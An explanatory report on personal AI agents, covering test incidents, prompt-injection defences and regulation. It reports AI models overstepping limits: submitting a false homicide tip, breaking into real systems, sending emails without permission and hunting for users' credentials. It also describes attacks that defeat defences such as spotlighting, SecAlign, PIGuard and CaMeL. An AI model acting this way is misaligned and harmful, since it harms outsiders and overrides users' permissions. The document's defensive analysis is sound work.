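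In one case the organisation's name did become public. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

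The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (the date given in CBS News' report on the "false homicide tip"). A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or given a victim's family false hope long before anyone corrected it.

In the Philadelphia case, unlike that of Ruth's hotel, the model met no obstacle. It carried out a vague instruction on a live website, and nothing stopped it from submitting what it wrote. A list of permitted sites or a rule against submitting forms would have avoided the problem. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of its October cases, but points out that people give agents vague tasks every day.

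Office and coding assistants can also exceed their permissions without being attacked. According to NDTV (2026), Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 described cases where the model sent emails without permission. Anthropic also saw Claude Mythos Preview search a computer's running programs for users' login details. If a coding agent finds a password this way, the password enters the context window and may also end up in the provider's logs. The programmer who asked for a bug fix then needs to replace the password, but may not know that it was exposed.

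### Harm before release

These cases suggest that safeguards added before release can still come after harm. The people affected had no connection with the product. An open-source maintainer had to fend off invented colleagues, and a company lost records to a model it had not bought.

A model can be more dangerous during testing than after release, because testers remove its filters to measure the worst it can do. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins that the company studied in depth. A law that requires more testing could therefore expose more outsiders to harm unless it also requires testers to contain the tests.

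Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. After the October cases, it switched off live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The UK institute is keeping some access but now wants a specific justification each time. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

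A sandbox, which seals a program off from other systems, can limit the damage an agent does during a test, but it also makes the test less informative. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A model that behaves well in an obvious simulation may behave differently in Ruth's mailbox.

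Anthropic's careful testing before release did not predict misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed real and simulated signals. It added such a test after an accident that reached real organisations showed the need for one.

If a legal duty to report incidents begins only when a product reaches users, it does not cover a model that breaks into a company's systems while its developer is still deciding whether to release it.

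## Technical safeguards and what they cost

After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic could cut its tests off from the internet. But Ruth's agent needs her mailbox and the web to book anything, so its provider has to leave that access in place and make it harder to abuse. Safeguards can act at several points, from the model's training to the moment before a tool runs. Most of them also block some things Ruth wants, so a useful test counts both the attacks that succeed and the ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

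### Training the model to rank instructions

Instruction ranking teaches the model to weigh text by its source. The developer's standing instructions usually rank highest, followed by the user's request and then text returned by tools. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the developer rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. If the training works, Ruth's agent ignores a command it reads in a newsletter and carries on with her request. No separate program checks whether it did. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such training reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that researchers have mostly tested it on plain language models rather than deployed agents.

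Two other methods don't require training the model. Spotlighting puts special markers around text from tools and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result.

Training a model to resist injection can also make it more vulnerable to some attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama 3.3 model with extra training against injection. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, one of which claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. SecAlign sent a reply in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. In a separate test, the user asked both models to flag suspicious emails. Neither obeyed the planted instructions, but SecAlign flagged 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original.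 This may be because SecAlign had learned to ignore the typical wording of attacks, which doesn't help it work out what the user has authorised.

### Filters that look for attacks

A filter is a separate program, usually a small language model, that reads each tool result before the agent's main model does. It scores how closely the text resembles an attack. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the scaffolding discards the text or removes the suspicious part.

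Discarding flagged text can help an attacker by removing information the user needs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's PromptGuard 2 filter with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent completed 60.0% of its tasks without an attack but only 20.8% under attack, because the software discarded the whole tool result whenever the filter flagged something in it. Ruth's mail search returns eleven emails as one result, so a newsletter that sets off such a filter could also remove the message about her contract, which is what the attacker wanted.

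A filter that receives only the email also lacks the information to judge it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed an authorisation that the user had not given. Two versions of Meta's filter scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither email contained the phrases that such filters are trained to detect.

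Filters that can compare the text with the user's request do better. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon tested one that removes instructions that conflict with the request. It cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%, and agents still completed 98.0% of tasks. It was weaker against attacks that misstated facts about the current situation, such as the size of an authorised refund. These succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for attacks that openly stated the attacker's goal.

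*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's next action rather than the wording alone. After a tool returns a result, it pauses and repeats the model's decision with a cleaned version of the text, without running any tools. If the planned action changes, the original text was probably driving it. *AgentSentry* then removes the instructions, keeps the facts and lets the task continue. In the main tests, no attack succeeded and the false alarm rate was between 2% and 5%.

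### How defences fare when attackers adapt

A developer's own report of almost no successful attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' original reports. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they face. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

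Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%. Two of the 12 defences mainly target users who seek harmful answers for themselves, so they matter less for Ruth.

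Unlike a stranger emailing Ruth, the attackers had plenty of computing power, and their automated attacks on filters had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken and did not measure how hard it was. But people also broke every defence they tried in a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

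*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the defence PIGuard against a language model that learned only whether its attacks had worked and had six rounds to improve them. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it let through only 4.6%. PIGuard therefore stops some attackers, especially when the underlying model is already hard to fool. But it also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and it reduced the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model.

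### CaMeL and the inbox

None of the 12 broken defences restricts the agent in the way CaMeL does. Debenedetti and colleagues published this design in 2025, and several of them also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. CaMeL assumes that hostile text will sometimes deceive a model, and limits what the deceived model can do. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design in detail. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to send her passport scan to the hotel in Lisbon:

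1. A planning model sees Ruth's request and the list of tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that searches for the booking email, extracts the hotel's address, opens the scan and sends it.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the emails.
3. A second model reads the emails and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't carry out a command hidden in an email.
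4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an outsider's email, and the scan is private.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter compares these labels with a policy. The policy might say that private files may go only to addresses Ruth typed herself or saved in her contacts.

A stranger could email Ruth to say that the hotel now collects passport scans at a new address, and the reading model might return that address. Separating the two models would not prevent the theft, because the plan would still match Ruth's request to email the scan to the hotel. The labels would prevent it because they show that the address came from an email, which causes the interpreter to block the file from being sent. Security engineers call this label tracking "information-flow control."

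CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a new action to the plan. If Ruth only asks whether anything urgent has come in, the plan has no step that marks messages as read, and a newsletter cannot add one, however it is worded. If the labels and policies are correct, CaMeL also keeps untrusted data out of any tool call where a policy forbids it. Both guarantees assume that Ruth's request and the tools marked as trusted are trustworthy.

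CaMeL does not guarantee that the agent's answer is true. The reading model still sees the newsletter and could leave the contract out of its summary, and Ruth would then miss her deadline even though no tool was misused. Untrusted text can also affect which branch of a plan runs, for example when the plan is to book a hotel only if the organisers have not already done so. The labels record where an address came from, not whether it is correct, so the policy in the example would also block the real hotel's address unless Ruth had saved it.

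### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that CAISI also used. It completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That drop is modest, but Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, averaging about seven steps each. For example, an agent may reach a shop's checkout page and find that it must log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models they tested. No attacks succeeded either, but that is easy to achieve when the agent completes no tasks.

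Zhang and colleagues at Amazon found a similar trade-off. CaMeL let through 1.3% of attacks but completed only 13.3% of tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence. The researchers wrote the policies and data labels for the test themselves, so different choices might have given different results. Still, a planner that can't read Ruth's mail will always struggle with a request such as "do whatever the organisers need from me".

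Nikolaou and colleagues check an agent's whole plan before it starts, so that the agent avoids running a long job that would fail at the last step. Suppose a policy requires Ruth's approval before the agent sends out any private file. Their software converts the plan into a map of possible paths and looks for a path where the agent sends one without asking her. If it finds such a path, it reports it to the planning model, which tries to write a better plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe plans.

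CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a screen, because the planner must plan for pages it never sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the planner write many branches in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches on AgentDojo.

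They emphasise that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. A task counted towards that figure if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Fides, a related design from Microsoft that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

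The protection is also weaker when an agent works through a screen. A policy can specify who may receive an email, but the same click could log in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out policies on data. They found that a fake notice in an advertisement could make the agent follow a branch already in its plan, and the two extra checks they tried did not reliably stop this.

### Progent's permission rules

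*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a checkpoint between the model and its tools. It applies least privilege to each task. A language model turns Ruth's request into a list of permitted tool calls, including details such as the recipient of an email. Ordinary code then blocks any call that does not match the list.

The list can change as the agent gets new information. If an email from the organisers asks for Ruth's slides, the language model may propose a rule that lets the agent upload them. A solver, a program that settles logical questions with certainty, then checks whether the proposal would permit any call that the old list did not. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but someone has to approve any change that adds them. Hostile text can therefore trick the language model into proposing more access, but the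 agent doesn't get that access unless someone approves it.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, even when the software automatically approved every request for more access. When a person reviewed the requests, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of changes needed a review.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that it doesn't address attacks that change what an agent writes but not which tools it calls. It also warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its rules. The approval step prevents this if the approver notices the problem.

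Two later tests show how much these results depend on the tasks. In the table below, "completed" is the share of tasks the agent finished when nobody attacked it, and "attacked" is the share of attacks that succeeded. DRIFT combines a plan made in advance with the filter Zhang and colleagues tested, which compares text with the user's request.

| | Li and colleagues: completed | Li and colleagues: attacked | Zhang and colleagues: completed | Zhang and colleagues: attacked |
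|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% | 37.8% | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 98.7% | 15.6% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% | 98.5% | 10.4% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 88.9% | 7.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 74.9% | 15.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 1.3% |

The figures from Li and colleagues are for GPT-4o, and those from Zhang and colleagues are averages over five models. Progent failed in different ways in the two tests. In the test by Li and colleagues, agents had more tools and longer jobs, and Progent's rules gradually blocked almost everything useful. The attacks at Amazon changed a detail, such as an amount, in a call that the task required. Progent's rules allowed the call because the correct amount was not known when Ruth made her request.

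Li and colleagues consider SecAlign a more practical choice because it completed 55.0% of their tasks and let through 9.0% of attacks. But they tested it against one well-known fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues had already raised its failure rate to 96% with adaptive attacks. A buyer who relied on either study alone would misjudge SecAlign.

The adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* are a fairer test of the restrictive designs, which mostly resist them. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points, though an agent could plan most of those tasks in advance. Another design, ROPE, lets the agent use a sensitive detail, such as a payment recipient, only if the detail can be traced back to the user. It also resisted the attacks well, with a similar loss of usefulness, but Ma designed it too, so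 an independent test would be more convincing.

Vague requests made every filter weaker. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, such as an online to-do list. A request like "Sort my inbox" is closer to the second kind. Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time for any kind of request.

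### Sandboxes

A sandbox controls the whole program instead of individual tool calls. The operating system or a virtual machine checks each attempt to open a file or connect to another computer and blocks any that isn't on a fixed list. Meta uses virtual machines like this for its agent Muse. If a malicious add-on tries to read the passwords on Ruth's laptop, the sandbox stops it even if the model is deceived.

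But a sandbox can't protect what the agent needs for its job. If the list includes Ruth's mail service, the sandbox can't distinguish sending her passport scan to a thief from sending it to the hotel. Agents that operate a screen are even harder to confine because, as Foerster and colleagues point out, software can inspect a browser's web requests but has no similar place to inspect clicks across a whole desktop. A sandbox also has to be set up correctly, and the one around Anthropic's hacking tests was not.

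### The Rule of Two and human approval

In October 2025, Meta published a rule for deciding when an agent needs supervision, which it called the Agents Rule of Two. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

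A person or some other reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs all three. Unlike Willison's trifecta, the rule also covers an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete Ruth's files but cannot send anything out.

Ruth's agent has all three properties as soon as she connects her mailbox. It could split the work by reading her mail in a session that can't send or change anything, then booking the trip in a fresh session from instructions Ruth typed herself. The split fails if the agent's memory carries text from one session to the next. It is also much less convenient, since Ruth has to read the summary and write the next request. Willison objected that two properties can also be dangerous. An agent with no private data can still do damage if it reads hostile text and can act on it.

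If the agent keeps all three properties, the safeguard is Ruth's approval. The scaffolding pauses before a risky tool call and shows her what the agent is about to do. This works if she understands the request and is paying attention. Suppose she gets 50 requests a day and one in a thousand is hostile. She will see a hostile request about once every 20 days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. Approval fatigue is when people stop reading requests under these conditions.

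The best large-scale evidence on how people respond to security warnings comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. People ignore many warnings, but how a product presents them probably matters a great deal. Browser warnings differ from approval requests because they interrupt the user's own task, while an agent asks about work the user has handed over.

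Fewer permission requests should help. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that a sandbox cut its coding agent's permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before doing things the sandbox made safe. Progent's 6% suggests that permission rules can help in a similar way. Neither figure measures whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. Most tests of defences don't include people. In Li and colleagues' tests, the agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers had to tell them not to.

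### Whether anyone can prevent injection completely

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose Ruth's agent reads an email saying that her manager has approved a more expensive hotel, and everything the agent can see is the same whether this is true or an attacker made it up. The agent must then act on the email with the same probability, *q*, in both cases. It obeys the attacker with probability *q* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates add up to 1, so making the agent stricter lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount.

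The proof applies only when the agent can't tell the two cases apart, and it doesn't show that such pairs will always exist. A cryptographic signature from the manager or a phone call would let the agent distinguish them. The argument is that an attacker can invent endless claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them.

The experiments in the same paper support this for ordinary assistants. An assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no architectural defence, sent a message without permission in 96.7% of 150 scenarios when it received emails that an automated attacker had refined over several rounds, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Clear limits also helped when there was no attacker and a colleague's email combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. In those scenarios, GPT-5.4 sent the forbidden message in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said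 that outside messages needed approval.

Designers of architectural defences claim only partial prevention. Foerster and colleagues, who published four months before the impossibility argument, say their design makes it impossible for hostile text to add an action that the planner did not write. They accept that an attacker can still supply false information to a step in the plan. Ma and colleagues say that CaMeL and ROPE resist any rewording of an attack as long as the policies are correct. Neither claim contradicts the impossibility argument, which concerns whether the agent should believe what it reads.

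They do disagree about how much usefulness an agent must lose to gain this protection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect agents to depend more and more on outside text, so that a defence which ignores it will block genuine approvals along with false ones. Foerster and colleagues found that many computer tasks depend less on such text than they appear to, and expect better planning models to recover much of the lost usefulness. The answer depends on what people ask agents to do. Almost all of AgentDojo's tasks suit a fixed plan and none of AgentDyn's do, but researchers wrote both sets, so neither shows what users' requests are like. Preventing nearly all injection looks achievable for a narrow agent that pays known suppliers, but probably not for one like Ruth's, which has to act on strangers' emails.

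### Which safeguards can wait

Some safeguards determine how the rest of the product works, while others can be attached to a finished one.

| Safeguard | When to build it in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which tools one session can combine | Early | Later limits take away features that users already rely on |
| Separate planning and reading models, with labelled data | Early | They replace the agent's basic loop, and the labels have to cover the data from every tool |
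| Sandbox | Mostly early | Developers build other parts around the access they have, although they can shorten a list of permitted sites later |
| Instruction ranking | Before each model's release | It requires access to the model itself, and a retrained model needs new tests |
| Permission rules | Early or later | They sit between the model and its tools, so the agent can stay largely the same |
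| Human approval | Early or later | Software can pause before a tool call, but only if risky actions have their own calls |
| Filters and checks like AgentSentry | Later | They work on text as it arrives, and a provider can update them on its own servers |
| Patches | Later | They repair particular flaws that nobody knew about at release |

A safeguard that is easy to add later may still protect less than one built in from the start. Progent can run as a go-between that needs no change to the agent's code, but this version doesn't cover tools built into the agent. A developer has to add a few lines of code to the agent to cover those. Late additions can also make a product slower. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, and some that act while the agent is running raised its costs to as much as three times normal.

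A company that buys an agent can filter its inputs or require approval for payments, but it usually can't retrain the model or separate planning from reading. If the provider didn't make these changes before release, the company has to wait for a new version or disconnect the agent from the mailbox.

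## The case for acting early and the case for waiting

Some safeguards for agents are much cheaper to build in before release than to add later, but a government that requires them early may choose the wrong ones. In early 2025, a legislator could reasonably have required spotlighting as a defence against prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues had broken it by the end of that year. A provider can replace a failed defence in its next update, but a legislature may need years to replace a law that requires it.

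### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. At first they can change it easily but don't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (Thierer, 2018) treats this as another form of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law.

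Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Later the effects were obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political obstacle, because groups that benefit from a technology form around it and resist control.

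Personal agents are somewhere between these two stages. Researchers have known about indirect prompt injection since 2023, but nobody knows how many people it has harmed. Developers have already built a great deal on the first designs. For example, changing how the Model Context Protocol describes tools to a model could affect many of the public tools in Stein's catalogue.

Croy objects that Collingridge treats ignorance as all or nothing. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict its effects far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car. Ruth's agent is more like the electric car. Fraud, leaked medical records and malicious browser extensions all existed before her agent did, so a legislator can foresee much of what may go wrong with her mailbox. Attacks that spread from one agent to another are harder to foresee. An early rule is therefore less risky when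 it addresses a familiar harm.

Collingridge thought people could respond to the dilemma by making decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and repaired at little cost. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still work tolerably when something goes wrong. For Ruth's agent, this could mean a payment tool that the provider can switch off without breaking the rest of the product, or stored notes that she can take to a rival service. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that many researchers cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work.

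Such flexibility costs money, and Croy points out that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some prediction of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Providers of agents are better placed because they can measure what a log or an approval step costs them, but they know much less about how many injuries either would prevent.

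### Who knows the risk, and who would pay for it

A government that has not yet written rules for agents still has courts, and the prospect of paying damages can make a provider careful before release. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared this incentive with direct safety regulation. According to Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the choice depends on four factors:

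- whether the authorities or the firms know more about the risk
- whether firms could pay in full for the harm they cause
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the mathematical version. A firm spends *x* on care, and an accident causing harm *h* happens with probability *p*(*x*). The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the combined cost of precautions and expected harm. A firm that faces only liability minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that somebody sues and *y* is everything the firm owns. If suits are uncertain, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm spends too little on care.

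The effect can be large. Suppose an accident would cause €100 million of harm and its probability is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the firm's spending on precautions in millions of euros. Society does best if the firm spends €9 million, which brings the probability down to 10%. If victims sue only one time in four, the firm acts as though the harm were €25 million. It then spends €4 million, and the probability of an accident is 20%.

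Regulation avoids this problem, but in Shavell's model the regulator can't observe each firm's risk, so it sets one standard that suits the average firm. That standard requires too much precaution from a provider whose assistant only reads calendars, and too little from one whose agent has a mailbox and a payment card.

The largest providers can learn more about the risk than regulators can, which favours liability for them, but their knowledge is incomplete. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts of its models' work, which no regulator could have done, yet one of its break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that knowledge is also scattered among the firms involved. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and customers may never hear about the failures.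 Some risks appear only when several firms' products work together.

Shavell extends the model to a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms don't. Regulation can then correct firms that underestimate the danger. Government institutes sometimes have this kind of knowledge about agents. The competition they helped to run in 2026 showed that attacks on the strongest models often work on weaker ones, which a small developer would not learn by testing its own product. For small developers, and for companies that buy agents, the regulator's extra knowledge favours rules.

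Ability to pay also depends on the firm's size. A large provider could refund many wrongly booked flights, but the developer of a free add-on probably couldn't compensate one company for a stolen database. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) notes that inability to pay is mainly a problem with small firms, although regulators often concentrate on large ones. However, one bad update to a popular model could cause more harm than even a large provider can pay for.

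Compulsory insurance would help when a firm lacks the money to pay for the harm it causes, and an insurer might demand better safeguards before selling a policy. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the reach of this pressure depends on how far liability extends. An insurer has little reason to demand safeguards against a leak if its customer could not be made to pay for it.

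The clearest argument for early rules is that those who cause harm may never be sued. Shavell was thinking of pollution when he described harm that is hard to trace or spread over many people, but agents can cause both kinds. Ruth may never notice that a newsletter made her agent hide a message, and her friend Tom may not know that she uses an agent. Even someone who suspects the truth may struggle to prove it, because the provider holds the logs. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that this lack of evidence systematically disadvantages people who seek compensation for harm from AI.

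If a faulty update leaked the contact lists of 100,000 people and each lost the equivalent of €50, the total harm would be €5 million, but hardly anyone would go to court over €50. Suing is even harder across national borders. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. A patient who gets bad advice may have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer shares responsibility.

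Whether liability or regulation costs less to administer depends partly on how often the harm occurs. Courts have to act only after someone is harmed, while a rule imposes costs on every product it covers, including the safe ones. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter from the US National Academy of Engineering, therefore describes liability as better suited to very rare events. For frequent small leaks, one rule about default settings at a few large providers would probably cost less than thousands of separate claims. The saving shrinks if officials have to recheck products after every update.

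Shavell thought societies had broadly made sensible choices in leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating major hazards to health and the environment. The same AI agent can cause both kinds of harm. A flight booked for the wrong week is like a typical accident, since the user can see the mistake, knows whom to complain to and can get the money back. A data leak from many mailboxes is more like pollution, since the people affected may not notice it or know who caused it. Rules before release are therefore easier to justify for data leaks than for booking mistakes.

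### Using rules and liability together

Shavell found that it is usually best to require a minimum level of care and also make firms pay for the harm they cause. The minimum can then be lower than it would be without liability, because liability gives the riskiest firms a reason to exceed it. He identified two exceptions. Liability adds nothing if lawsuits are so unlikely, or firms so poor, that no firm would go beyond the minimum. If every victim sues and every firm can pay in full, liability is enough by itself.

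Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also support combining the two, but for a different reason. They consider negligence, under which a firm pays only if a court decides it wasn't careful enough. Even if every victim sues and the firm can afford to pay, the firm doesn't know in advance how much care the court will expect.

In the 1987 working-paper version, the firm minimises *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*), where *C* is the cost of precaution, *A* is the expected cost of accidents, and *R* is the probability that a court will find the precaution inadequate. Spending more on precaution prevents some accidents and improves the firm's chances in court when one happens anyway.

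If the firm has a good idea of what the court will expect, the second benefit is large, and the firm may take more care than society needs so that it safely meets the court's standard. If it has very little idea, each extra euro it spends on care barely changes its chances of being held liable, and it takes too little care. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little.

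Agents today are probably closer to genetic engineering in 1987. A provider can't look up how many attack tests a court would consider enough, or whether it would be negligent to let an agent open a mailbox and a browser in one session. A minimum standard narrows the range of possible outcomes, because the firm knows that courts will expect at least that much. Kolstad and colleagues show that the best minimum is normally below the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit prompts firms to take the remaining care. They also show that a minimum makes matters worse if firms were already too cautious. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the proof by adding one mild assumption.

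Firms often ask for protection from lawsuits in return for following rules. In *Risk-Sharing in the Design of Environmental Policy*, Segerson (1986) explains why full protection would be a mistake when regulators can observe only some of a firm's precautions. In her example, inspectors can easily check how a company built a landfill, but not how carefully workers handle waste each day. If daily handling affects the risk, the company should still pay something when waste escapes. She accepts a limit on the amount when the possible losses are so large that firms fear them out of proportion.

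Schwartzstein and Shleifer are more sympathetic to firms. Courts make errors, and the fear of an unpredictable judgment can discourage a firm from offering something useful. They argue that in some situations a firm that complies with a safety standard should not be liable at all.

Segerson's argument fits personal agents better. An inspector can confirm that payments require Ruth's approval, but can't easily check how thoroughly the provider's staff investigate a strange entry in the logs. Much of the care that protects her happens after release, so a checklist completed before launch can't cover it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument is stronger for a small developer that could lose everything in a single lawsuit.

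### What early rules could get wrong

Adam Thierer's book makes the best-known case for letting people build first. The Mercatus Center, the research group that published it, defines permissionless innovation as letting inventors proceed unless somebody can make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and dealing with other problems later if they appear. It contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which authorities restrict an innovation until its developers can show that it will cause no harm.

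Many supporters of precaution ask for less than that. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This allows products with some risk, just as Thierer's version allows some early limits. The main disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence, and how much.

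Whether to act now on agents or wait depends on what counts as evidence of harm. Critics can easily show that agents are vulnerable, but they have far more trouble finding confirmed victims. People who think a serious vulnerability is enough evidence will want rules now, while those who require confirmed victims will want to wait.

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer expects precaution to lead to fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth. These losses are easy to overlook because people don't miss products that never existed. If a law had required CaMeL in 2025, for example, Ruth's agent would have been well protected against injection but unable to do many of the jobs she wants done.

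Acting early can also limit what society learns from experience. In the first edition of his book, Thierer warns that society learns less when fear of the worst case guides policy. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes him as saying that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, which became safer only through trial and error. Such learning has already happened with agents. For example, Anthropic added a test after its models' break-ins.

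Waiting also has what economists call option value. It lets a government choose the best rule once it knows more, instead of risking being stuck with its first guess. This option is most valuable when knowledge is growing quickly and laws are hard to change, as is the case with agents.

Early rules can also target the wrong risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for relying on classifications made in advance. The act sorts AI systems largely by intended use and identifies the most dangerous models mainly by their capabilities, with the computing power used in training as a rough measure. Neither is a good guide to the risk from Ruth's agent, because its intended use is whatever she asks for and its danger depends heavily on whether she connects her mailbox and payment card. The article argues that rules should focus more on how agents operate in real settings than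 on their technical components.

An early rule could also reduce competition by leaving the market to the firms that already dominate it. A certificate that costs €1 million would take half the annual revenue of a company with €2 million in sales, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one with €10 billion. Exempting small firms would reduce this burden, but *Regulating AI Agents* warns that rules limited to large developers may miss capable agents from smaller ones. OpenClaw, the subject of the Dutch warning, began as an open-source project and would be a likely candidate for such an exemption.

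Some scholars who favour more work on compensation also doubt that regulators can foresee enough. Tran argues that even with sophisticated lists of risks, regulators can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only when people use a system in the real world. In her view, researchers have concentrated on prevention and neglected the questions of who should pay victims, how much and how soon. She looks to vaccine injury schemes and nuclear liability for models, including shared funds. Her argument supports preparing the response to harm in advance and leaves room for preventive rules.

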